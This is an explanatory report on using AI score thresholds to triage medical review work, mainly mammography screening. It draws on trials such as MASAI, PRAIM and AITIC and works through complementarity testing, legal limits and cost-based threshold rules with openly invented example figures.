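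Radiologists and AI can also disagree about calcium deposits. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* (2025) examined 41 findings that radiologists considered suspicious but the AI scored low. Nearly all were tiny calcium deposits, and eight of the 41 proved malignant. The AI scored those eight barely higher than the harmless ones, so a slightly lower threshold would not have singled them out.

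These studies used different products, thresholds and groups of women, so a programme has to look at its own cases to find out which cancers its filter would miss.

### Test for complementarity on local cases

For each past case, the test needs an AI score from the version that will run, a decision that a person made without seeing the AI's result, and the true answer. The person being tested should not help determine the true answer. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the true answer and another radiologist's reading as the human decision.

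A cancer found at screening is in the screening records only because a radiologist flagged it, so using those cancers alone makes radiologists look better than they are. Zeng and colleagues recommend including all interval cancers, ideally by linking the data to a cancer registry.

The test should compare the AI with the human review process planned for actual use. If two radiologists and a consensus meeting will decide the escalated cases, the comparison should use their joint decision. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a medical news outlet, that her Dutch figures would probably not apply exactly to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

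The programme then applies the planned threshold and sorts the escalated positives into four groups, according to whether both the person and the AI, only the person, only the AI, or neither got them right. It does the same for the escalated negatives. It also counts the cleared cases separately to show what people would have caught there. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) points out that a combined system can be unfair even if the person and the AI are each fair on their own, so the programme should repeat the counts for each relevant group of people.

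Only the cases where one was right and the other wrong show which is more accurate. McNemar's test compares their numbers, b and c:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the two were equally accurate. In the study of second-breast cancers, 66 against 38 gives 7.5, which is good evidence that the AI found more. The German study's 10 against 13 gives only 0.4, yet 23 of the 115 cancers were found by only the radiologists or only the AI. McNemar's test checks whether one is more accurate than the other, not how well they complement each other, which depends on how large both numbers are.

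Small samples can reveal large differences in accuracy but not small ones. In the worked example, suppose that either the person or the AI, but not both, is right on 20% of the escalated cases. If the person is 92% accurate and the AI is 78% accurate, about 80 cases are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the person is only 80% accurate, about 3,900 cases are needed for the same chance. Only positive cases count when comparing sensitivity. The illustrative programme escalates 68 cancers per 10,000 examinations, so it would need more than 570,000 examinations to collect 3,900 cancers.

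Rare cancer types are even harder to assess. The AI in the German study found 8 of 12 triple-negative cancers and the average radiologist found 10, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points in the AI's favour to 47 in the radiologist's. Even if the AI cleared none of 70 past cancers, its true rate of clearing cancers could still be about 4%. A larger archive would narrow these margins, but its decisions would still come from people reviewing an unfiltered caseload.

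If people do no better than the AI on some group of cases, sending them more of those cases will not help. A second opinion might help, or information that the AI lacks, such as earlier images or the patient's history. The programme can test either change by asking reviewers to judge the same past cases again with the extra help, without seeing the outcome.

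## Choose how much the filter may decide alone

Several screening programmes have tested different designs on women who came for screening, rather than only on past cases. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, in which one radiologist instead of two read most examinations. Letting the AI clear some examinations without any radiologist reading them saves more work, but the evidence for it is weaker, and more healthy women were recalled in the main trial of that design.

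### One reader instead of two

The Swedish MASAI trial, in which the AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination, enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After the radiographer took the images, the image-storage software randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The radiologists knew which group an examination was in, but the women and radiographers did not. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read.

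Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report workload, detection and recalls in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) add two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
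| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | ratio 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |

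This design can't save much more than 44%, because every examination still needs one reading. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that 92% of examinations in the AI group scored 1 to 9 and so went to a single radiologist. The 7% that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers.

The researchers took precautions in case single reading went badly. They allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to do it. They also monitored whether the recall rate fell below its pre-trial level, and could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Any filter also needs a default route for cases it can't score. In this trial, the software failed to score 306 examinations (0.8%), and these went to standard reading.

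The results come from one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI product. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience, so a programme with less experienced readers has less reason to expect the same results from single reading.

### What non-inferiority establishes

The main purpose of MASAI was to test whether AI-supported reading would lead to more interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates lay below 1.20. The upper end was 1.18, so it passed narrowly.

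In a programme of 100,000 women, double reading at the Swedish rate would leave 176 interval cancers. The best estimate for AI-supported reading is 155, with a confidence interval of 114 to 208. The trial therefore makes an increase of more than about 32 interval cancers unlikely, but it does not establish that the two methods are equally good or that AI-supported reading is better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) attributes the 12% reduction to AI, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time if the methods were equal.

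The margin is also a value judgement, and Lång and colleagues explain that they set it by weighing interval cancers against workload. A programme that cannot find enough radiologists may accept a possible 18% increase in interval cancers in exchange for 44% fewer readings. One with enough staff might want a narrower margin, but the trial was too small to test one.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but easy to misread. With interval cancers counted as misses, screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. Two randomised groups of this size should contain roughly the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Without AI, some of these would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis), and chance may account for part of the difference.

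These extra cancers raise sensitivity even if the programme misses as many as before. If the total were 420 and the number of interval cancers were still 93, as in the control group, sensitivity would be 77.9%, more than half of the way from 73.8% to 80.5%. The types of cancer give some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers.

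### The same idea in Denmark and France

The screening programme in Denmark's capital region introduced a similar design for everyone at once in November 2021. One senior radiologist read each examination with a low score, and two read each of the others with AI support. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it.

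Readings fell by 33.5%. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, while recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46%. The recall result is better than in MASAI, where recalls did not fall, but this before-and-after comparison also reflects everything else that changed. The typical gap since a woman's last screening grew by about 18%, from 845 to 993 days, and detection rose by about the same proportion. Cancers had more time to grow, so the programme might have found more of them even without AI. The longer gap does not explain why recalls fell, or why a larger share of the invasive cancers measured 1 cm or less.

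The programme also raised its threshold midway, sending mammograms with scores up to 5 to a single reader until May 2022 and those with scores up to 7 after that. The published figures therefore average results from both thresholds. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* notes that the minimum follow-up of 180 days was too short to count missed cancers properly.

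A French simulation from 2026 is weaker evidence. *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* (Murphy) reports that researchers ran an AI system on 55,589 past mammograms from a programme that gives a second reading only to examinations judged negative at the first. The AI rated 76.6% of the examinations as low risk. The 77% in the headline refers to second readings. If a radiologist still did every first reading, total readings would fall by about 38%, similar to the reductions in Sweden and Denmark.

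In the simulation, 183 additional recalls led to 12 cancer diagnoses, one of them in the low-risk group. With so few cancers, the true share in that group could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 38%, so the study is weak evidence of how many cancers the second readers would no longer catch.

### No reader for low-risk examinations

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a filter that clears some examinations without a radiologist reading them. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. The researchers applied two strategies in parallel to every examination rather than randomising the women. One was standard double reading. In the other, examinations that the AI system Transpara rated low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

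The filter reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, much more than single reading can. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 24.4%). Recalls rose by 14.8% (9.0 to 20.6%) and failed the trial's non-inferiority test. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% but mistakenly says that it passed the test.

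For every 1,000 women, the AI strategy therefore led to about seven more recalls and one more detected cancer. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%. Some programmes would accept this trade-off, but one that introduced the filter to reduce its total workload would have to staff more follow-up examinations.

Recalls rose only among women who had ordinary digital mammography, by 1.3 percentage points, and detection in that group rose by 1.6 per 1,000. Almost half the women instead had digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a set of slices. In that group the filter saved slightly more work, and recalls and detection stayed level. Letting the filter clear examinations therefore does not always increase recalls.

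Every woman went through both strategies, so differences between groups of women cannot explain the results. But each woman has only one follow-up. If a flag under either strategy led to a recall, doctors treated the cancers that only one strategy found, and nobody can know when they would have appeared under the other. MASAI had two separate groups, so it could compare interval cancers.

Lång and colleagues also provide some evidence of what the last human reader contributes. In MASAI's interim data, single readers read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, about one in 5,000. At the 50 examinations an hour that the researchers assume, they read for about 100 hours per cancer found. If nobody had read those examinations, the saving in readings would have risen from 44% to about 81%, but screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers.

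These figures rest on only six cancers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 14,000 to one in 2,300. The radiologists could also see that the scores were low, so they may have read less carefully and missed some cancers.

Radiologists also respond to information that isn't in the image. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls from single-read examinations followed from symptoms the women had reported. Software that analyses only the mammogram could clear a woman who has told the radiographer about a lump. A programme that lets software clear examinations therefore needs a rule that sends every woman with symptoms to a human reader, whatever her score.

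A cautious programme can introduce single reading first and count the cancers that its own radiologists find at each score. It can then estimate how many cancers it would miss if the filter alone cleared the lowest-scoring exams, and decide whether the radiologists' hours would be better spent elsewhere.

### A label on examinations that people still read

In PRAIM, the German study with the optional AI viewer, the AI made no decisions. The viewer tagged examinations as normal when the AI's confidence was high, and warned radiologists who had judged an examination normal if the AI rated it highly suspicious. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. This variety is an advantage over MASAI, but PRAIM did not assign examinations at random.

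An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI viewer. Eisemann and colleagues learned during the study that some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in the viewer, then switched for the rest to their usual software, which had better zoom functions and made consensus meetings easier. As a result, the AI group contained too many easy examinations, and a direct comparison would have been misleading.

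The researchers changed their analysis to correct for this. For each examination they estimated a propensity score e, the probability that it would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They then weighted the examinations as follows:

weight in the AI group = 1 − e

weight in the control group = e

Suppose a pair of radiologists had 1,000 examinations tagged normal and used the viewer for 900 of them. Each of those 900 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 100 a weight of 0.9, so both groups count as 90 examinations. The method is called overlap weighting because it gives the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with the viewer as without it, and none to those from a pair that always used it.

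The table shows how much the result depends on this step. All rates are per 1,000 women, and differences shown without a confidence interval were calculated from the published counts.

| | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
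| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to +1.7) |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a large increase in recalls into a slight decrease. Radiologists who recall many women may have used the viewer more often, in which case the adjusted figures are the right ones. But the adjustment accounts only for who read the examination and whether it was tagged normal, so it would not correct for radiologists choosing which software to use based on what they saw in the image.

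Eisemann and colleagues tested for leftover bias by replacing the AI with a placebo that should have no effect. The estimated difference in detection was 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to +11.6%. A bias large enough to explain the whole 17.6% is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software and updated the AI models three times during the study.

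The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared every examination it tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group (4.9 to 29.9%), and recalls 15.0% lower (11.2 to 18.6%). Radiologists found 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers despite a normal tag, and those would have been missed.

This scenario leaves the radiologists' decisions on all other examinations unchanged. In AITIC, where two radiologists actually read only the examinations the filter left, recalls rose by about as much as the German model predicts they would fall. The countries, products and forms of AI support differed, so this result does not refute the model, but it does show that a programme shouldn't count on fewer recalls before it has tried the filter with its own radiologists.

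### Changing only the order

Reordering the queue carries the least risk of a missed case, but it may achieve little. In an English trial reported in March 2026, AI moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue, but patients did not receive a cancer diagnosis any sooner.

The wait for a reading is only part of the time to a diagnosis. Suppose a patient waits 3 days for an X-ray report and then 40 days for a scan, an appointment and a biopsy. An immediate report would shorten the total by only 7%. Before buying such a system, a hospital should measure how much of its delay comes from the reading queue. Reordering helps more where treatment can start as soon as someone has read the image.

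### Filtering and AI markings came together

In MASAI, detection rose by 29% although most examinations had one reader fewer. Removing a reader does not find more cancers, and a filter that clears examinations can only remove recalls and detections. If radiologists had judged the remaining examinations just as before, AITIC would have had fewer recalls and no gain in detection. Apart from chance and differences between individual readers, the increases in both trials must come from a change in how radiologists read.

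The studies cannot tell us what caused that change, because each AI strategy altered several things at once.

| | Reading that the AI removed | What the AI showed radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Second reading for scores 1 to 9 | The score on every examination, and marks on suspicious areas for scores of 8 or more |
| Danish programme | Second reading for scores up to 5, later 7 | Marks on examinations with two readers |
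| AITIC | All reading of low-risk examinations | AI support on the others |
| PRAIM | None | A normal tag, or a late warning |
| GEMINI | None in live use | Nothing until after the routine decision |

The marks may have drawn attention to cancers that radiologists would have overlooked. Radiologists may also have searched harder, or required less evidence before a recall, because they knew an examination came from a high-risk list. In MASAI, they were also told to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Lång and colleagues report that radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women in this category in the interim analysis, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. That is more than half of the cancers found in the AI group, but radiologists would have noticed many of them without the instruction.

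Lång and colleagues chose this mixture deliberately, expecting high scores to help readers miss fewer cancers and low scores to help them raise fewer false alarms. MASAI is therefore a good test of the filter, scores and marks together, but a poor guide for a programme that plans to use the filter while hiding the scores and marks, or for an organisation whose software sorts cases without marking anything in them.

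PRAIM's results can be used to roughly separate the effect of the warnings from that of the normal tags. Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting a warning, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, and the adjusted gain in detection was 1.0 per 1,000. Most of the gain therefore appears to come from the warnings and little from the normal tags. In GEMINI, the Scottish evaluation, de Vries and colleagues kept the AI's opinion from the routine readers and called in senior colleagues when only the AI had suggested a recall. This shows what the AI adds as a separate reader, but not how people read a filtered caseload, because the routine readers still saw the full one.

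A trial could separate the effects by assigning examinations to four groups: standard reading, a filter without markings, markings without a filter, and both. It would need about 200,000 women to compare any two groups as precisely as MASAI did. A programme that already uses a filter can answer part of the question more cheaply by hiding the markings on a random half of the escalated examinations and comparing detection and recalls between the two halves.

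In February 2025, the UK government announced the EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), with plans for nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. EDITH will test whether one radiologist with AI support can safely do the reading that now takes two, so it will not settle whether a programme can do without a human reader. With more than six times as many women as MASAI, it could detect smaller differences, and its 30 sites will show how much results vary from place to place.

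### Legal limits on clearing without a reader

No woman in AITIC depended on the AI alone, because two radiologists also read every examination in the standard way. A programme that lets AI clear examinations in routine use loses this protection and may also break the rules. Eisemann and colleagues explain that Germany's binding national screening guideline provides for two independent radiologists. This is an obstacle to single reading as well as to clearing by AI alone. In the United States, federal rules require each mammography report to name the physician who interpreted the images, and the FDA's triage category does not cover clearing either.

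Product approval can be a separate obstacle. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* presents the Spanish results, but the company's clearance for Transpara covers its use as an aid while a radiologist reads, not as the sole basis for a decision. A hospital that used it to clear examinations without a radiologist would exceed the approved purpose, however good the trial results are.

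Liability is less clear than either of these. Lång and colleagues describe leaving the final recall decision to radiologists as a practical way to meet existing medicolegal requirements, and contrast this with the legal uncertainty of AI that reads alone. According to Allegretto, the Spanish researchers also call for more work on the legal questions. Before a programme lets AI clear any examination alone, it should have written answers from its regulator, the manufacturer and its insurer on whether this is allowed and who is responsible if the AI misses a cancer.

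## Set the score threshold

A programme can choose its threshold by assigning values to catches, reviews and false alarms, or by working out how many cases its staff can review and clearing the rest. Both methods put a value on a missed case, but the second does so only implicitly, often without anyone noticing.

### The break-even rule

Escalating a case brings a benefit only if the case is positive and the reviewer catches it. It costs a review every time, and a false alarm whenever the reviewer flags a negative. Escalation therefore pays when

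q × h × V > r + (1 − q) × f × F

Here q is the probability that the case is positive, h is the hit rate (the chance that the reviewer catches a positive), V is the value of a catch, r is the cost of a review, f is the chance that the reviewer flags a negative, and F is the cost of a false alarm. Solving for q gives the lowest probability worth escalating:

q > (r + f × F) / (h × V + f × F)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a review costs 4, catching a positive is worth 20,000, the hit rate is 0.8, the false-alarm rate is 0.03 and a false alarm costs 100. Reviewing a negative then costs 7 on average, 4 for the review and 3 for the risk of a false alarm. A case is therefore worth escalating if its probability of being positive is above 7/16,003, or about 1 in 2,290.

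| Change to the example | Escalate above |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,290 |
| A catch is worth 10,000 | 1 in 1,140 |
| The hit rate is 0.4 | 1 in 1,140 |
| A review costs 8 | 1 in 1,450 |
| A false alarm costs 300 | 1 in 1,230 |
| The false-alarm rate is 0.014 | 1 in 2,960 |

Most cancers that the AI clears will be found eventually, so the value of catching one now is the benefit of finding it earlier. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian analysis in which treatment cost about 14,500 Canadian dollars for the earliest stage and more than 500,000 for some advanced cancers. In the same analysis, further tests cost about 86 dollars per recall, not counting the woman's time and worry. In the invented example, a false alarm costs 25 times as much as a review. For Norway, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) allows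 a minute for each of two readings and an hour for each recall, so a recall takes about 30 times as much radiologist time as a review.

### Judge the last band, not the average

To use the rule, a programme has to convert each AI score, such as 6, into a probability by looking up what share of its past cases with that score were positive. Bergan and colleagues give the counts for 99,489 Norwegian examinations of 74,941 women. Clearing scores 1 to 5 would remove 55.4% of examinations, including 15 of the 688 screen-detected cancers. Clearing scores 1 to 7 would remove 70.8%, including 21 of the cancers. The table also includes the invented costs.

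| AI scores | Examinations | Cancers radiologists found | Yield | Value of catches | Cost of reviews and false alarms | Net gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 55,150 | 15 | 1 in 3,680 | 300,000 | 386,000 | −86,000 |
| 6 and 7 | 15,297 | 6 | 1 in 2,550 | 120,000 | 107,000 | +13,000 |
| 1 to 7 | 70,447 | 21 | 1 in 3,350 | 420,000 | 493,000 | −73,000 |

Radiologists had found these cancers, so the yields already account for the hit rate. The break-even yield is therefore 7/20,000, or about 1 in 2,860, rather than 1 in 2,290.

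At these prices, the threshold belongs between scores 5 and 6. Scores 6 and 7 together contain 1 cancer in about 2,550 examinations, and reviewing them gains 13,000. A manager who looks only at the average for scores 1 to 7 would clear them all, because 1 cancer in 3,350 examinations is too few to repay review. But that average is low because of scores 1 to 5.

But the band contains only six cancers, so its true yield could range from about 1 in 6,900 to 1 in 1,170. The false-alarm rate matters just as much. In the study by Larsen and colleagues, Norwegian radiologists falsely recalled 1.4% of women with scores of 1 to 7. Using that rate instead of 3% lowers the break-even yield to 1 in 3,700, and reviewing even scores 1 to 5 would then be just worthwhile.

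The hit rate also has to come from the score band being considered. Another 20 women with scores of 6 or 7 had interval cancers, so double reading had caught 6 of the 26 cancers in that band, or 23%. Some of those 20 cancers were probably not yet visible at screening. A planner who applied the general hit rate of 0.8 to all 26 would predict 21 detections instead of 6.

### Other ways to choose a cut-off

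Early studies of pre-filters reported totals at several cut-offs. In 2019, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues found that clearing scores of 1 and 2 removed 17% of examinations and 1% of cancers, while clearing scores up to 5 removed 47% of examinations and 7% of cancers. Their data contained unusually many cancers, some of which doctors had found by other means, so the losses in ordinary screening would probably be smaller. They tested whether the radiologists' average AUC fell by more than 0.05, and only the cut-off of 9 failed. Clearing scores up to 9 removed 27.5% of the cancers but lowered the AUC by only 2%, so the change in average AUC can't be used to set a threshold.

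A year later, Karin Dembrower and colleagues in Stockholm looked for the largest share of women they could clear without missing any screen-detected cancer. Ridley's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports that, among 7,364 women, 547 of whom had cancer, they could clear those with the lowest 60% of scores. Clearing 70% missed 0.3% of the cancers, and clearing 80% missed 2.6%.

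A threshold that missed no positive cases in past data may still miss some later. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) describes a system for tissue samples. Its developers chose thresholds that excluded no positive cases in their past data. The system then excluded 70.1% of the checks for malignancy during surgery, and 2.7% of the excluded cases were positive.

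Shafie and colleagues allow for this by calculating a 99% upper confidence limit for the cancer rate among cleared cases. For scores 1 to 5 in Norway, 15 cancers in 55,150 examinations give a limit of about 1 in 2,060. That is higher than the break-even point of 1 in 2,860, so even this large study can't show with 99% confidence that the yield is below break-even. The limit also describes the cleared group as a whole, so a very low cancer rate at the lowest scores can offset a rate at the highest cleared score that is high enough to justify human reading.

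*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compares two further criteria on 114,229 American mammograms. It uses Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of cancer within a year.

| Clear scores up to | Share cleared | Cancers that radiologists had caught | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 1 in 1,370 |
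| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 1 in 600 |

The 44,093 examinations between the two cut-offs include 111 of these cancers, or about 1 in 400. Under the invented values, both cut-offs are far too high, and the filter should clear only the lowest-scoring 10% of examinations. The same values justified clearing 55% in Norway, so a programme that adopts another's values can't also copy its workload reduction.

The cut-off of 0.20 maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Escalating one more case raises J only if that case is more likely to be positive than the caseload average, here 1 in 132. Maximising J therefore means clearing every case with below-average risk, and giving one missed cancer the same weight as 131 unnecessary reviews. This is a poor default for a filter, because an AI false positive usually leads only to an unnecessary reading.

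The lower cut-off is meant to avoid a net increase in missed cancers. This depends on radiologists finding 30% of the 129 cancers they had previously missed among the escalated cases, once their caseload is smaller and has a higher proportion of cancers. They would then find about 39 more cancers, which would more than offset the 30 lost through filtering. Bernstein and colleagues stress that the 30% is hypothetical. If radiologists found only 10%, the filter could clear 21% of examinations, and if they found 70%, it could clear 53%. Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't by itself justify clearing more cases. Radiologists would probably find many of the same additional cancers with a stricter filter, so the programme could keep both the stricter filter and the extra detections.

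### When capacity sets the threshold

A clinic whose radiologists can review 30,000 examinations can't escalate 45,000, even if the cost calculation favors it. It has to rank the cases, review from the top and stop when time runs out. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that when reviews are limited, it is best to choose the cases with the largest expected savings and stop early if the next case would save nothing. Each additional review saves no more than the one before. An upper limit works better than a quota that staff must fill, because a quota can force them to review cases that aren't worth the cost.

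A capacity limit also implies a maximum that a programme will pay for a catch. If reading costs 7 per examination and the programme leaves unread a score band that would have yielded 1 catch in 2,550 examinations, it is declining to pay 17,850 for a catch. The table repeats this calculation for the Norwegian scores, keeping the false-alarm rate at 3%.

| Share of examinations staff can review | Scores they read | Last band left unread | Yield of that band | A catch must be worth less than |
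|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 6 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 1 in 3,680 | 25,700 |
| 29% | 8 to 10 | 6 and 7 | 1 in 2,550 | 17,900 |
| 21% | 9 and 10 | 8 | 1 in 405 | 2,800 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 1 in 349 | 2,400 |

Moving the threshold from 7 to 8 spares reviewers another 9% of the examinations but cuts the implied value of a catch by more than four-fifths. A director who values a catch at 20,000 can use the third row to argue for more staff, because reading the examinations with a score of 8 would cost about 60,000 and find 21 cancers, worth 420,000.

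Some products make it easy to choose a workload without thinking about value. According to Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, the makers of Transpara calibrate its scores so that each score from 1 to 10 contains about 10% of normal examinations. A cut-off of 5 therefore means reading about half the examinations. Local figures can differ. In Norway, a fifth of all examinations had a score of 1.

Capacity also limited the thresholds for Google's system in Britain, although that system was meant to replace a second reader. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the team aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's and the predicted number of arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual number. The initial thresholds were based on mammograms from about 2016 and pushed the recall rate over its limit in 2023,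 so the team reset them after about two weeks.

### When review costs more than the errors it prevents

Yu and colleagues tested the cost rule on environmental monitoring. Their AI uses weather and river data to predict whether the Columbia River in the north-western United States will be warmer than 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm salmon. For each day, either the prediction stands or an expert reviews it. In the main scenario, a review costs 1, a false alarm 3 and a missed warm day 100.

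With the cost of a miss lowered to 5, the system cost more with review (0.275 per day) than with the AI alone (0.268), even though the simulated expert was always right. Review reduced the system's cost by 19% at a miss cost of 10 and by 78% at a miss cost of 100.

The rule did worse than the AI alone because it relied on estimated probabilities. With exact probabilities it could never do worse, because it would escalate nothing when no case was worth reviewing. The estimates are hardest to get right when a miss carries a large loss. If that loss is 100, a day that the AI calls safe deserves review when the chance of error is above 1%, and the team had only 1,195 past days for estimating such small risks. A simpler rule based on the AI's own confidence was slightly worse at ranking errors but had a lower loss, at 0.416 per day against 0.567.

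The researchers then let the expert make mistakes. The AI was right on 93% of the escalated days, so an expert had to be right more often than that to improve accuracy. An expert who was right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.6%, while one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%.

An expert who was right only 70% of the time still reduced the daily cost from about 2.6 for the AI alone to 1.56, because misses cost so much more than false alarms. Without an expert, an AI that raised the alarm more readily reduced it to 0.60. An organisation should therefore compare review with a better-chosen automatic threshold as well as with the AI's default setting.

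The study used only simulated experts, who made errors equally often on easy and hard days, which real reviewers are unlikely to do. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating reviewers' accuracy from audited decisions, and the audit should use escalated cases.

### Separate thresholds by breast density

Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, and women who have it are more likely to develop cancer. Bergan and colleagues grouped examinations into four grades of density. The AI gave the top score to 36 of the 38 screen-detected cancers in extremely dense breasts, but only 68 of 81 in the least dense. They therefore considered clearing examinations with scores up to 9 for women with extremely dense breasts and up to 7 for everyone else.

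Compared with a single cut-off of 7, this would clear another 1,268 examinations and miss 2 more cancers, or 1 in every 634 examinations. Treating the second-densest group the same way would clear a further 4,904 and miss 10 more cancers, or 1 in 490. Both rates are far above 1 in 2,860, so at the invented prices radiologists should read these examinations.

A different adjustment may be warranted, because four of the six cancers with scores of 6 or 7 were in women with the least dense breasts, a rate of 1 in 654 examinations in that group. The next density grade had none in 7,800. But this pattern is based on only four cancers and appears only after sorting the data into groups, so a programme should check for it in new data before acting on it.

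The threshold should differ between two groups if radiologists detect cancer better in one of them, even if a given score corresponds to the same probability of cancer in both. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, report that double reading caught 93.5% of cancers in the least dense breasts and 62.8% in the densest. At these hit rates, escalation is worthwhile when the probability of cancer is above 1 in 2,670 for women with the least dense breasts and above 1 in 1,800 for women with the densest. The rule gives less human attention to the women with the densest breasts, whose cancers radiologists often miss, even though their rate of interval cancers in Bergan and colleagues' data was ten times that of women with the least dense breasts. An alternative is to raise the hit rate by offering them a more sensitive test, such as magnetic resonance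 imaging (MRI).

### A second threshold for highly suspicious cases

At the top of the scale, the AI could recall a woman without waiting for a radiologist. This saves the review and finds cancers that the radiologist would have missed, but it also recalls healthy women whom the radiologist would have dismissed. Direct recall pays when

r + q × (1 − h) × V > (1 − q) × (1 − f) × F

Norwegian radiologists found 617 of the 704 cancers in examinations with a score of 10, a hit rate of 88%. With this rate and the other figures from the example, direct recall is worthwhile when the probability of cancer is above about 4%. Cancer was present in 6.8% of examinations with a score of 10, so following this rule would mean recalling all of these women. They make up 10.5% of everyone screened, compared with a recall rate of 3.2% in Norway in 2024.

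Few clinics could test so many women, which suggests that 100 is too low a weight for a false alarm. The calculation favours direct recall because it assumes that follow-up tests would find every cancer, including those found up to two years later. On that assumption, a false alarm would need a weight of about 190 before it was worth having a radiologist review the average examination with a score of 10. At that weight, the break-even yield at the bottom of the scale becomes 1 in 2,060, and examinations with scores of 6 and 7 are no longer worth reviewing. A weight that looks reasonable at one threshold should therefore be checked at the other.

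A narrower top band avoids most of this problem. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes a Danish simulation with 249,402 screenings in which the AI cleared those with low scores and recalled only those with very high scores. This design halved the number of readings and gave the best overall results of the three tested.

Dembrower and colleagues applied their second threshold after the human reading. They proposed MRI for women with very high AI scores whose mammograms both radiologists had judged normal. Ridley reports that offering MRI to the top 1% could have found up to 72 cancers that otherwise appeared between screenings or at the next one. Extending it to the top 5% could have found up to 174, or about 25 more for each additional 1% of women. The choice of this threshold therefore also depends on how many more cancers lowering it could find.

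### Who should set the values

Reviewers and statisticians can measure hit rates and false-alarm rates, but deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting for each case caught is a judgement about other people's health. There are several ways to choose this number.

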